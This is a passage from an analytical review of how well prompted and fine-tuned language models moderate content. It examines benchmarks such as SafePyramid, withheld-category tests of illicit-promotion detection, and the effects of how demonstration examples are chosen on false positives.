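*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test of unfamiliar rules. It used 1,000 artificial conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of about 20 rules on average. In the easiest policies, the model could judge each rule separately. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The hardest policies put such rules in invented concepts and terms, to stop the model from relying on what it already knew about safety. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, named exactly the right set of broken rules in 54.0% of the easiest cases, 35.3% of the middle ones and 12.9% of the hardest.

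This is a strict way of scoring, because one mistake among 20 rules makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time on each rule would get all 20 right in about 54% of cases:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Accuracy of 90% on each rule would give an overall accuracy of about 12%, close to the result for the hardest policies. On that assumption, the error rate per rule rose from about 3% at the easiest level to about 10% at the hardest. Applying one added clause about exam-sitting, written in ordinary English, is much easier than applying a whole policy of invented terms. But accuracy also fell between the easiest and middle levels, which is a reason to keep exceptions few and simple.

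### Models trained for moderation

A model trained specifically for moderation might seem the best choice for applying a written policy. On ModerationBench's random posts, two such models did worse than general models from the same families, even though all of them had Bluesky's policy:

| Model | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
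| Llama 4 Scout (general) | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (general) | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

Meta trained Llama Guard to detect a fixed list of harms in conversations with chatbots. With that list, it achieved an F1 of only 0.14 on the random posts, so Bluesky's policy did help. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that the developers of the Llama Guard family trained and evaluated each version on a single set of categories and did not examine what happens when the policy changes.

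*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion parameters that is designed to adapt to new policies. The model takes a yes-or-no question about a piece of content and returns a score. Some of its training texts appear twice, once with a question about a harm they contain and once with a question about a similar harm they don't contain. The model reached an F1 of 91.3% on its developers' own test of adaptability, for which a language model wrote both the matching texts and the near misses. That result provides little evidence of how often the model would flag everyday posts.

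The way Majumdar and colleagues used Shieldstral may explain many of its wrong flags. They asked it ten questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as unsafe if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. If the model wrongly answered yes to each question 4% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would flag about a third of harmless posts:

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34

A higher threshold might have reduced this. The general Mistral model is also eight times larger than Shieldstral, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of moderation training from that of size.

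*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, suggests why putting a new policy in the prompt may not be enough. A moderation model trained on fixed labels can learn to connect surface features of a text directly with "safe" or "unsafe", and keep doing so when the rules change. The team trained its own model on content whose correct label depended on the accompanying policy. For example, adding an exemption could change an item's label from unsafe to safe. On a test with changing rules, this model was 74% accurate, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size. This training seems to help, but about a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong.

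OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test of the gpt-oss-safeguard models, which were released in October 2025. Each prompt contained several policies, and an item counted as correct only if the model's verdicts under all of them were right. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 32.5% for the model it was based on and 43.2% for the much larger gpt-5-thinking. Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, reached 52.2%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per prompt, so accuracy on a single policy could be much higher. On ToxicChat, a public collection of chatbot queries, the larger model's F1 was 79.3%, slightly below gpt-5-thinking's 81.0%.

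OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on enough good labels can still do better than a model prompted with a policy. A policy prompt could therefore handle a new trade at first, while moderators label what it flags. If the trade becomes common enough, a classifier trained on those labels could take over.

The computing power such a model needs also limits where a platform can use it. OpenAI says safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. For biology and self-harm, it first runs small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that content. A platform that copied this arrangement could miss a new kind of abuse even with a good rule against it, because a classifier trained on older categories might never pass the posts to the larger model.

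### Someone has to define the abuse

Someone has to notice a new kind of abuse and work out what distinguishes it from harmless content before a policy can name it. Software can help write the policy, but someone still has to supply some starting information about the harm. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tests a system that expands a small amount of this information into a full policy, and compares that policy with a prompt containing three unsafe and three safe examples.

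Until then, the model has only the policy's general clauses. These may be enough for a post that openly offers stolen passports, but they are less useful when sellers use code words. A rule against selling methamphetamine won't help the model with a post offering "pork" unless the model learned in pretraining that the word can mean methamphetamine, or a moderator has added it to the policy.

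## Can the model recognise a category for which it has no examples?

Before anyone has labelled posts or written a rule about a new kind of abuse, a model can rely only on its pretraining and on examples of other kinds. Wu and colleagues tested this by leaving one category of illicit promotion out of the prompt at a time. On average, Mistral-7B still flagged 83% of the posts in the missing category, compared with 92% when the prompt included a few examples of it. The result is weaker than it looks because the experiment counted missed posts but not false alarms.

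### The withheld-category test

The model had to label each text "illicit" or "benign". The instructions described illicit promotion only in general terms and listed no categories, so a withheld category was missing from the rules as well as from the examples. Wu and colleagues took each of 12 categories in turn as the target and tested it with three kinds of prompt:

- **No demonstrations:** the instructions alone.
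- **Withheld:** 64 demonstrations, half of them benign and half illicit, with none from the target category.
- **Included:** the same mixture, but with a few illicit examples from the target category.

The demonstrations were chosen at random because retrieval by similarity would have favoured some categories over others. If the 32 illicit examples were spread evenly over 12 categories, an "included" prompt had only two or three examples from the target category.

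The table gives the percentage of each category's posts that the model flagged.

| Category | No demonstrations | Withheld | Included | Withheld minus included (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 90.1 | 95.5 | 94.6 | +0.9 |
| Others | 88.6 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Drugs | 91.0 | 95.6 | 97.3 | −1.8 |
| Counterfeits | 68.3 | 85.7 | 88.2 | −2.4 |
| Data theft | 69.2 | 92.3 | 95.7 | −3.5 |
| Pornography | 85.0 | 82.2 | 86.4 | −4.2 |
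| Fraud | 51.2 | 87.8 | 93.8 | −6.0 |
| Gambling | 59.9 | 67.1 | 80.4 | −13.2 |
| Weapons | 66.0 | 79.3 | 93.9 | −14.6 |
| Money laundering | 84.9 | 76.0 | 91.2 | −15.2 |
| Surrogacy | 75.0 | 76.4 | 98.8 | −22.4 |
| Advertising | 72.6 | 62.7 | 91.8 | −29.1 |
| Average | 75.2 | 82.6 | 91.9 | −9.3 |

Wu and colleagues emphasise that more than half of the categories lost less than 6 points when withheld. Seven of the twelve did, although fraud was only just below 6, and the other five lost between 13 and 29 points.

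The losses look larger when counted as missed posts. On average, the model missed 8% of a category's posts when it had examples and 17% when it had none. Even for fraud, one of the seven categories with a small loss, misses doubled from 6% to 12%. For surrogacy, they rose from about one post in 80 to almost one in four.

The benefit of seeing other categories was also very uneven. Fraud, data theft and counterfeits improved by 17 to 37 points over the prompt without demonstrations and account for 86% of the total gain. The other nine categories gained just over 1 point on average.

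The model did worse on pornography, money laundering and advertising when it was given examples of other categories than when it was given none. "Advertising" means services such as faking engagement on social media and manipulating search rankings. These offers can read like ordinary marketing, so any ordinary marketing among the benign examples may have taught the model to let them through. Wu and colleagues instead suggest that advertising and surrogacy have less in common with the other categories.

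Surrogacy is the clearest case of a category that the model had to be told to flag. Examples of drugs, weapons and other trades barely helped, but a few surrogacy examples raised the share of surrogacy posts flagged from 76% to 99%. Detection of advertising and weapons also improved greatly once the prompt included examples of them. A platform that finds a handful of posts from a new trade therefore has good reason to label them and add them to the prompt immediately.

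### Did the model get better, or just flag more?

All the test posts for a category were illicit, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. To find out whether the demonstrations helped the model distinguish illicit posts from harmless ones, we also need the share of harmless posts that it flagged with the same prompts.

Wu and colleagues report that the model wrongly flagged 12% of harmless posts when the prompt had no examples, 16% in the "included" setting and 22% in the "excluded" setting (their term for withheld). The last figure is hard to interpret. In the other results, "excluded" means that the prompt had no examples of the category being tested. For harmless posts, that would leave only illicit examples, yet Wu and colleagues describe every "excluded" prompt as also containing harmless ones. The 22% might instead be an average over prompts that each left out one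 illicit category.

The difference matters for the main conclusion. Suppose a test had equal numbers of illicit and harmless posts, with the illicit ones spread evenly over the 12 categories. Overall accuracy would then be:

| Prompt | Illicit posts flagged | Harmless posts passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 75.2% | 87.9% | 81.5% |
| Withheld, if 22% of harmless posts were flagged | 82.6% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
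| Withheld, if 16% of harmless posts were flagged | 82.6% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| Included | 91.9% | 84.3% | 88.1% |

If the false positive rate was 22%, the model was slightly less accurate overall with examples of other categories than with no examples. If it was 16%, the same as in the "included" setting, those examples raised overall accuracy by about 2 points. Much of the apparent improvement on unseen categories could therefore come from the model flagging more posts of every kind. Examples of the target category helped more clearly, raising overall accuracy by almost 7 points.

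Neither figure measures how many false alarms a new category would cause. A detector for exam-sitting must let through advertisements for tutoring, and one for commercial surrogacy must let through news reports and personal stories about it. Wu and colleagues do not report results for harmless posts on the same subject as the withheld category. On a live platform, where most posts are harmless, a false positive rate of 16% or 22% would also produce far more wrong flags than correct ones.

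### How new were the categories?

The withheld categories were probably not new to the model, even though the prompt left them out. Wang and colleagues had described most of them publicly by April 2024. Without any examples, Mistral flagged 91% of the drug posts and 90% of the hacking posts, so it already associated them with the word "illicit". The experiment therefore shows only how a model performs when a platform has no examples of a trade already familiar to the model.

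The posts also came from the same two collections as the demonstrations, and all the hacking and fraud posts came from the search collection. The model may therefore have recognised the usual format of these advertisements, as the random forest described earlier does, instead of what they were selling.

"Others" is a doubtful category to count among the seven with small losses. It combines harassment services from Twitter with everything that did not fit the search study's categories, so withholding it doesn't test the model on any one new trade. Without "Others", six of 11 categories lost less than 6 points.

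Wu and colleagues don't report how many test posts each category had or how much the results varied between random sets of demonstrations. A measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 11 points either way with 50 posts, and about 3.5 points with 500. Chance is unlikely to explain the large losses for surrogacy and advertising, but it could easily explain the one-point gain for hacking.

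The experiment also doesn't compare prompting with a fine-tuned classifier. A classifier that only separates illicit from harmless posts might catch some posts from an unseen category. The results therefore don't establish that prompting handles new categories better than fine-tuning, even though that is the main reason to use prompting.

In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) collected 2,742 messages and posts in 25 categories and asked nine language models to label each one as a scam, clean or uncertain. The prompted models handled unfamiliar scams better than a fine-tuned BERT classifier did. The researchers think that knowledge from pretraining contributed, so a scam that was new to BERT could still be familiar to the larger models.

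Even the best models, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's o1, were still unreliable, scoring only about 65% and 64%. Part of the difficulty was the "uncertain" label, which the researchers gave to the 29% of items that even experts could not classify without more information.

### Withholding other kinds of abuse

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with toxic comments as the missing category. They gave Llama 3 8B up to 128 examples drawn from text messages, some of them spam, and film reviews, with negative reviews counted as harmful. With enough of these examples, the model flagged over 98% of toxic comments, even though the prompt contained none. When the prompt had few other examples, adding one or two toxic comments or a definition of toxicity helped a lot. With 16 or more other examples, the definition made little difference.

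The 98% is again a share of only the harmful posts. Zhang and colleagues list a high false positive rate as a key limitation of the method, and the prompt also treated ordinary complaints about films as harmful. A model that learned to flag negative language in general would catch most toxic comments, along with many harmless ones.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports the idea that examples of one category can change how readily a model flags others. When they labelled a few toxic comments as benign, the false positive rate on text messages and film reviews fell. They suggest that the new labels made the model less likely to label anything harmful. Adding illicit examples could have the opposite effect.

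Hate speech provides a larger test, although it used fine-tuning instead of prompting. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, combined 36 English datasets into a training set of about 650,000 examples and used it to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They then trained nine more versions, each without the training data from one of their nine test datasets. The tests covered 17 tasks, mostly scored by macro-F1, with these average results:

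| Model | Average score over 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned without the test dataset's own training data | 56.4 |
| Fine-tuned on everything | 70.3 |

The model gained 20 points from training on all the datasets and 6 from training on all but the target dataset. The proportion was somewhat higher in the illicit-promotion test, where examples of other categories gave about 7 of 17 points, but that figure does not account for false alarms. In both cases, most of the gain came from examples of the target itself.

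When a dataset is left out of training, its category may still be familiar to the model because another dataset covers the same task with similar posts. Edman and colleagues marked the tasks that had no equivalent in the remaining training data. Three of these were classification tasks, which are the closest match to a new kind of abuse. Their average score was 39 for the original model, 47 when the dataset was left out and 68 when it was included. Training on other datasets therefore helped somewhat with new tasks, but the model still scored 21 points lower than the version trained with the relevant examples.

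On six of the 17 tasks, training on other datasets made the model worse than the original. Three of those tasks were to decide whether abuse was aimed at a particular target. The answer was yes for 51%, 85% and 88% of the training examples in the three datasets. Edman and colleagues suspect that the datasets used different labelling rules or collection methods, so a model trained on one could learn patterns that were wrong for another. A platform that trains a model on labelled examples from elsewhere takes the same risk.

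Edman and colleagues also tried putting examples in the prompt, but no version did as well as instructions alone. This is another reason not to assume that examples of known abuse will help with a new kind.

*PolicyMem* (2026) reports a much smaller loss for a system that checks chatbots' responses against stored representations of safety policies. The test left out each of five taxonomies (lists of harm categories) in turn. The average AUROC was 0.958 with all five taxonomies and 0.930 for the one left out. Unlike the share of illicit posts flagged, AUROC doesn't rise just because a model flags more, so this result is better evidence that the system can tell harmful responses from harmless ones.

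But leaving out a taxonomy may not remove its harms from the training data, because a category such as violence probably appears in several taxonomies. AUROC also doesn't determine what score is high enough to flag a post, and a platform has no labelled posts from the new category to help it choose one.

*CoPE* (2025) includes drug sales in its tests of a small model that labels content according to a written policy. Its developers kept a random selection of posts and policy variations out of training. Random selection would normally leave other policies on the same harm in the training data, so this mainly tests whether the model can follow a new version of a rule.

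### New categories and new policies for images

In *SafeVision*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a moderation model on nine kinds of harmful image and then tested it on eight categories they describe as new: alcohol, blood, bullying, cocaine, fire, guns, gambling and cults. These categories were supposed to be new to the model's moderation training, but the prompt defined each one and gave four examples, written as text because harmful images are difficult to collect.

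In this test, the 8-billion-parameter version of SafeVision did about as well as GPT-4o and another large general model, and much better than two specialised moderation models. But most of the eight categories were not really new. The definitions used in training already mention alcohol, drugs, guns, bullying and fires, and the violence category covers injuries. Gambling and cults are the only two without an obvious equivalent. Xu and colleagues show the eight categories' scores only in a chart, so it is hard to judge how much worse the model did on those two.

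A smaller version of SafeVision, with 2 billion parameters, tended to keep using the categories from its training even when the prompt defined new ones. The larger version improved with up to four examples but got worse with more.

Xu and colleagues also report that LLaVAGuard, one of the specialised models, scored zero on a set of weapon images, and attribute this to unseen categories. That explanation is doubtful because LLaVAGuard scored 91% on cigarette images, which Xu and colleagues put in the same category as weapons. The weapons set also had only 89 images.

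*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* uses the same images to test models under different policies. The test has 62 pairs, each with a harmful image and a copy edited to remove the harmful part. People labelled the images under five policies, from one that allowed all of them to one that banned even kissing, under which 59% were labelled unsafe. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, on one policy at a time.

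After training on the most permissive policy, the model labelled every image safe. It scored 100% on that policy and zero on the other four. This failure was predictable, because "safe" had been the correct answer to every training question.

Training on the strictest policy raised F1 on that policy from 70% to 84%, while scores on the three intermediate policies changed by less than 4 points. Accuracy on the most permissive policy fell from 47% to 41%. Most of the weakness under the two most permissive policies, where the paper describes severe drops, was there before this training. The original model's F1 was 21% under the second most permissive policy, compared with 71% under a policy close to ordinary social norms. So the original model also had trouble when a policy differed from what people usually consider harmful.

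Llama Guard's results show why testing only one kind of image can mislead. Under the policy that allowed everything, it scored 100% because it flagged nothing, but its F1 was zero under three of the other four policies. The withheld-category test has the opposite weakness, because a model could score well on it by flagging everything.

### Noticing that a category is new

Even when the model correctly labels a post from an unseen category "illicit", the platform can't tell from that label that a new trade has appeared. The model also has to recognise that the post fits none of the categories for which it has examples.

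In *Prompting for the Unknown*, Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt (2026) tested this ability on short customer requests, such as questions to a bank or commands to a voice assistant. They hid 20% of the request types from four open models, then either asked the model to choose among the known types, with "unknown" as an option if it was unsure, or asked it directly whether the request was an outlier. The models detected more of the hidden types when asked directly, but made fewer false reports with the "unknown" option.

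On known types, the language models often made mistakes on the same requests as traditional classifiers designed to learn from a few examples, with a correlation of 0.50. On hidden types, the correlation was only 0.14. A platform that ran both could therefore find unfamiliar posts that one alone would miss, though it would also have to review the false reports from both. Illicit promotion is likely to be harder to classify than customer requests, because sellers may deliberately make a new offer look familiar or harmless.

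### Would newer models do better?

No published study appears to have repeated the withheld-category test on the leading models of 2026. The Bluesky tests described earlier included GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5, but their prompts defined every label. The Mistral-7B results are a poor guide to how well the best current models would recognise an unseen category.

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) describes asking the more recent GPT-5 and four models run on the researchers' own computers whether each text looked like a scam, without giving them examples. The share of missed messages varied by type, and every model had the most trouble with "wrong number" scams. These often begin with a message apparently meant for someone else, and the request for money comes only later in the conversation. A more capable model can't detect a scam from an opening message that contains no evidence of one,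 but it might if it had the rest of the conversation.

Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the tests by Topcuoglu and colleagues, so a leading model would probably flag more fraud and gambling posts than Mistral did without examples. It would also be more likely to know the slang and the usual ways of selling. Surrogacy is different because even a model that knows the law well can't infer from it what a particular platform bans.

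## Does similarity between categories explain which new ones are caught?

Wu and colleagues explain their uneven results by suggesting that a model catches new kinds of illicit promotion because they resemble the kinds already in the prompt. They attribute the large losses for surrogacy and advertising to "higher semantic divergence from other illicit categories". But they did not measure how similar the categories are, so the only evidence that surrogacy is unlike the others is the loss itself, which makes the explanation circular. Other evidence suggests that similarity helps a model recognise more posts of a kind it has examples of, but is a poor guide to whether a platform's rules cover a new kind.

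### Measuring similarity

Testing the idea would take little work, because Wu and colleagues already used embeddings to retrieve demonstrations. The first step is to average the embeddings of all the posts in each category c:

m(c) = sum of the embeddings in c / number of posts in c

The similarity between a withheld category and the closest category left in the prompt is then

s(c) = the largest cosine similarity between m(c) and m(k), for any other illicit category k

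The last step is to rank the 12 categories by s and again by the accuracy they lost, and to compare the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a category's two ranks, and n is 12. ρ is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If similarity explains the results, the categories with the closest neighbours should lose the least, so ρ should be strongly negative. With only 12 categories, ρ would have to be below about −0.59 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

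Several things could distort the result. Posts may have similar embeddings because they are in the same language or come from the same platform, and all the hacking and fraud posts came from search engines. An average may also represent a mixed category poorly. "Counterfeits" combines fake accounts, fake certificates and fake goods, and its average may not resemble any of them. Finally, advertising might be fairly close to other illicit categories but even closer to ordinary marketing, so a better measure would subtract each category's similarity to the harmless posts.

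Research on hate speech has compared similarity with performance in this way, using classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on another. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), a review, found only one study that had measured how similar the datasets were. In that study, posts labelled "hate speech" in one dataset were very different from posts with the same label in another, and other researchers had found that classifiers transferred poorly between the two.

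Overall similarity between datasets explained only part of the results in *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022). Transfer was worst between the two datasets that differed most, but looking separately at keywords and types of abuse revealed much more. Implied abuse was difficult for a classifier to detect when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, and harder when it was tested on a different one. The classifier in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) did worst on racist and sexist tweets about topics that overlapped little with its training labels, but recognised every tweet in the topic of explicit abuse. So how openly a post breaks a rule can matter as much as its subject.

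### Similar categories with different results

Wu and colleagues provide one indirect measure of similarity. While looking for new categories, they tried clustering embeddings of the posts with DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They rejected it because it merged trades they wanted to keep apart. One cluster combined hacking, counterfeiting and fraud, and another combined surrogacy, gambling and pornography.

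These clusters allow a rough test of the similarity explanation. Each of the six trades shared a cluster with two others, so when the researchers withheld one, the prompt could still contain examples of the other two. With surrogacy withheld, for instance, it could contain about six examples of gambling and pornography in total, if the illicit examples were spread evenly. If similar examples were enough, withholding any of the six trades should have only slightly reduced the share of its posts that were flagged. The table shows the average percentage of posts flagged in the withheld-category test.

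| Cluster | No demonstrations | Withheld | Included | Points lost when withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, counterfeits, fraud | 69.9 | 89.7 | 92.2 | 2.5 |
| Surrogacy, gambling, pornography | 73.3 | 75.2 | 88.5 | 13.3 |

Examples of other trades raised detection by 20 points in the hacking cluster but by only 2 in the surrogacy cluster. The hacking cluster had more room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Fraud and gambling both started low, at 51% and 60%, but fraud rose to 88% and gambling only to 67%.

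The test is crude because DBSCAN can link posts in a long chain, so two categories may share a cluster without being close on average. Wu and colleagues mention the clusters only as examples, without distances, and neither includes advertising. With three trades in each cluster, some of the difference could also be due to chance. But similarity doesn't easily account for surrogacy, which lost 22 points even though the prompt could include both of the other trades in its cluster.

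### What the theory of domain adaptation adds

Domain adaptation is the study of what happens when a classifier developed on one kind of data has to work on another. It helps explain why closeness in topic may not be enough. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a classifier's error on new data. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of small samples, it is

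error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The distance d depends on the family of classifiers considered. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some share of the old data and some share of the new data, and d is twice the largest gap between these two shares across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new data that any one classifier in the family achieves. If λ is large, no single classifier in the family works well on both.

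The proof is short. Let h be the classifier in use and h* the one with the smallest total error. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often on the new data than on the old. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives

error on new data (h) ≤ error on new data (h*) + ½d + error on old data (h) + error on old data (h*)

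λ is the sum of h*'s two errors. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of the old data, ½d is 10% and λ is 2%, it will be wrong on at most 17% of the new data.

Ben-David and colleagues illustrated the theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used clothing reviews as the new data and reviews of other products as the old. To estimate the distance without the positive and negative labels, they trained a classifier to tell which product type a review came from. The more easily it could do so, the greater the distance. Training on more distant products led to more errors on clothing, so similarity did predict performance. But they also had good reason to expect a small λ, because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for a book as for a coat. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, so the formula gave no useful limit on the error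 rate.

For prompted models, the formula is only an analogy. A language model can act as almost any classifier, depending on its prompt. Some pair of these classifiers would agree on every old post and disagree on every new one, which would make ½d equal to 1, so the formula would allow any error rate. It is also unclear what counts as old data, because the model may have learned about the withheld trade in pretraining. The formula gives only an upper limit on error, so a large distance doesn't mean that the model will fail.

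The definition of d is still helpful because it depends on where possible rules give different results. Take two rules, "flag whatever is a crime almost everywhere" and "flag whatever this platform bans". They give the same result for stolen passwords and heroin but could differ on every surrogacy post. The model therefore can't learn which rule to apply from examples of passwords and heroin, however closely the surrogacy posts resemble other advertisements. Gambling and pornography examples suggest that the platform bans more than obvious crimes, but don't establish that it bans surrogacy. The cosine similarity of two average embeddings contains none of this information.

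*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a similar warning about λ. Adaptation can fail even when the distance between the old and new texts is zero, if no single classifier labels both correctly.

### Sales language, intent and the law

One alternative explanation is that the model detects the language of illicit sales, such as a messaging account, a promise of discretion or an offer to take payment afterwards. This could explain why examples of one trade help with another. It explains the failures less well, because surrogacy and gambling posts are also advertisements with contact details.

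Wu and colleagues also suggest that the model infers malicious intent from the context. That fits hacking, data theft and fraud, which have obvious victims and lost little when withheld, but it fits poorly with money laundering, which lost 15 points despite its plainly criminal purpose. Their definition of money laundering includes recruiting people to take part, and a recruitment post may look like an ordinary job advertisement.

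The law may explain more. Gambling, pornography, surrogacy, weapons sales and online marketing are all legal in some form in some places. Hacking for hire, drug dealing, counterfeiting, data theft, fraud and money laundering are crimes almost everywhere, although some places allow the sale of cannabis. Leaving out the mixed category "Others", the average percentages of posts flagged were:

| Trades | No demonstrations | Withheld | Included |
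|---|---|---|---|
| Legal in some form somewhere | 71.7 | 73.5 | 90.3 |
| Crimes almost everywhere | 75.8 | 88.8 | 93.5 |

Without examples, the model did nearly as well on trades that are legal somewhere as on widely criminal ones. Adding examples of other trades raised detection by 13 points for the widely criminal trades but by only 2 points for those that are legal somewhere. Most of this gap disappeared when the prompt included examples of the trade itself. This pattern would be expected if examples of other trades taught the model to flag crimes more readily, but not which legal or partly legal trades the platform also bans.

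This division is rough and based on results that were already known, so it can suggest an explanation but not confirm it. Money laundering doesn't fit, and neither does pornography, which lost only 4 points.

Similarity also cannot settle which new categories are caught because a post's embedding stays the same when the rules change. Bluesky's guidelines, as reproduced by Majumdar and colleagues, allow consensual adult content if it has the right label, and do not mention surrogacy. A pornographic post that counts as illicit in the Twitter collection could therefore be acceptable on Bluesky, even though its text and its similarity to other posts would be the same.

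Simple experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could remove contact details and prices from illicit posts, or write advertisements for harmless services in the same style, to see how much the model relies on sales language. To test the effect of the rule, they could add a sentence to the instructions saying that the platform bans surrogacy, without adding examples. If detection rose from 76% to nearly the 99% that the model reached with surrogacy examples, the model had mainly lacked the rule. Wu and colleagues did not try this.

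### Similar posts that break no rule

Majumdar and colleagues tested how often Bluesky posts that resemble rule-breaking ones also break the rules. They searched 40 million posts from March to June 2025, using embeddings that combined each post's text and image. For each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, they took the most similar unlabelled post. Only 34.6% of these unlabelled posts were unsafe, so flagging them on similarity alone would have been wrong about two times in three.

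That figure is probably lower than the share for all similar posts, because the search skipped posts that Bluesky had already labelled, and most of those were unsafe. The test also covered harms such as nudity and threats, not illicit sales. But many harmless posts resemble illicit promotion too, such as news reports about drug sales and advertisements for tutoring.

Similarity is still useful for choosing which posts to check. The posts similar to moderated ones were about 13 times as likely to be unsafe as random posts. But a model had to read them alongside the policy to decide which ones broke the rules. With Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, Gemini 3.5 found 87% of the unsafe posts in this set, and 80% of the posts it flagged were unsafe.

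### Why the nearest examples can mislead

Using similar posts as demonstrations can also increase false positives. Majumdar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing examples from past moderation decisions: at random, by closeness to the average post for each label, or by closeness to the post under review. Across ten models, the average false positive rate on random Bluesky posts was 17.2% with random examples, 13.6% with those closest to the label average, and 28.7% with those closest to the post under review.

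Much of the increase came from posts that the models wrongly called rude. Across all ten models, these errors rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with the nearest ones. With the nearest examples, Llama 4 flagged 49% of random posts and 31% of posts by news outlets, universities and similar organisations. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that some models were matching superficial features of the words or pictures. The effect varied greatly between models, and Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged at most 23 of the 1,000 random posts, whichever examples it had.

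Running the whole benchmark through Gemini 3.5 also cost more with the nearest examples ($494) than with typical ones ($113). Typical examples are the same for every post, so the system can process them once and reuse the result, while the nearest examples change with each post.

These results seem to contradict those of Wu and colleagues, who found that retrieving similar demonstrations worked better than choosing them at random. The mix of labels in the prompts may explain the difference. Their pool was half illicit and half benign, and they describe ranking demonstrations only by similarity, with no fixed number for each label. For a harmless post, this method would therefore tend to retrieve other harmless posts, whose labels would match the correct answer.

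The Bluesky prompts instead had ten examples for each of nine harm labels and only ten safe examples, whatever post was being classified. For the open models, the researchers split the task into three parts to save memory. The part on rudeness, intolerance and threats had 30 harmful examples and ten safe ones, and the safe ones all came from verified organisations. If someone swore about a late train, the nearest examples would be 30 angry posts labelled as violations and ten posts from institutions that rarely swear, so nothing in the prompt would show that a harmless post can contain swearing.

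Typical examples had the same imbalance but caused fewer false alarms, probably because the average rude post is a clear personal attack and doesn't look much like a complaint about a train. The nearest examples may also include more of Bluesky's labelling mistakes, because a harmless post may well be closest to other harmless posts that Bluesky wrongly labelled.

Retrieving only past violations as examples can help a system catch more violations but lower its precision. *UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a video moderation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that retrieves the three most similar examples from a store of about 100,000 past violations and adds them to the prompt. In a simulation, this raised the share of previously missed violations that the system caught from 51.1% to 53.6%, but lowered precision from 85.4% to 78.3%. The reported "violation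 rate" rose from 1.34% to 1.48%. If that rate is the share of videos flagged, the system made about 15 more correct flags and 125 more wrong ones per 100,000 videos.

In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2024) used a more balanced mix of examples. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify requests to AI systems using the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. They then tested the model on a new set of requests for images, scoring it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.229 with only the original examples to draw on, and 0.791 after the researchers added labelled examples from the new source without retraining it.

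This result shows how much relevant examples can help, but the test may have been unusually easy once the model had them. The unsafe texts were requests for images and the safe ones were captions of ordinary photographs, so the model could have told many of them apart by style alone. The study also didn't compare the balanced set of examples with an unbalanced one, so it doesn't establish that the balance made the difference.

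A platform that retrieves similar examples should therefore include harmless posts by ordinary users that resemble the one under review. This should reduce false alarms, but it could make a new trade harder to catch. If an advertisement offers to sit someone's exam, the nearest labelled posts might be from tutors, all marked "benign", and the model might copy that label. Most of the small models that Wu and colleagues tested did copy the label when the prompt contained an exact copy of the post. Nobody knows how serious this problem is, because the withheld-category test used only random demonstrations. Repeating the test with retrieval would show whether retrieval, which works best for known trades, makes a model worse at catching new ones.

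## How many of the flags are wrong on real traffic?

Most of the tests above used collections in which harmful posts are far more common than on a live platform. Wu and colleagues also ran their detector on 100,000 unlabelled search results and 100,000 unlabelled tweets. They used Mistral-7B with 32 demonstrations retrieved for each item, then checked 1,000 randomly chosen predictions per platform by hand. On Twitter, recall was 92.4% and precision was 68.7%, so about three in ten flags were wrong. For search results, they report only F1, which was 0.839, close to that of a random forest designed for search data.

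The better result in the abstract of *Seeing the Unseen*, an accuracy of 92.6%, comes from a separate, curated test set, although the same sentence mentions the 200,000 items. Each platform supplied half of the test set, and the reported rates imply that about 47% of it was illicit.

### The mixed test set

Wu and colleagues used the mixed set to compare the prompted model with two detectors built for a single platform:

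| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
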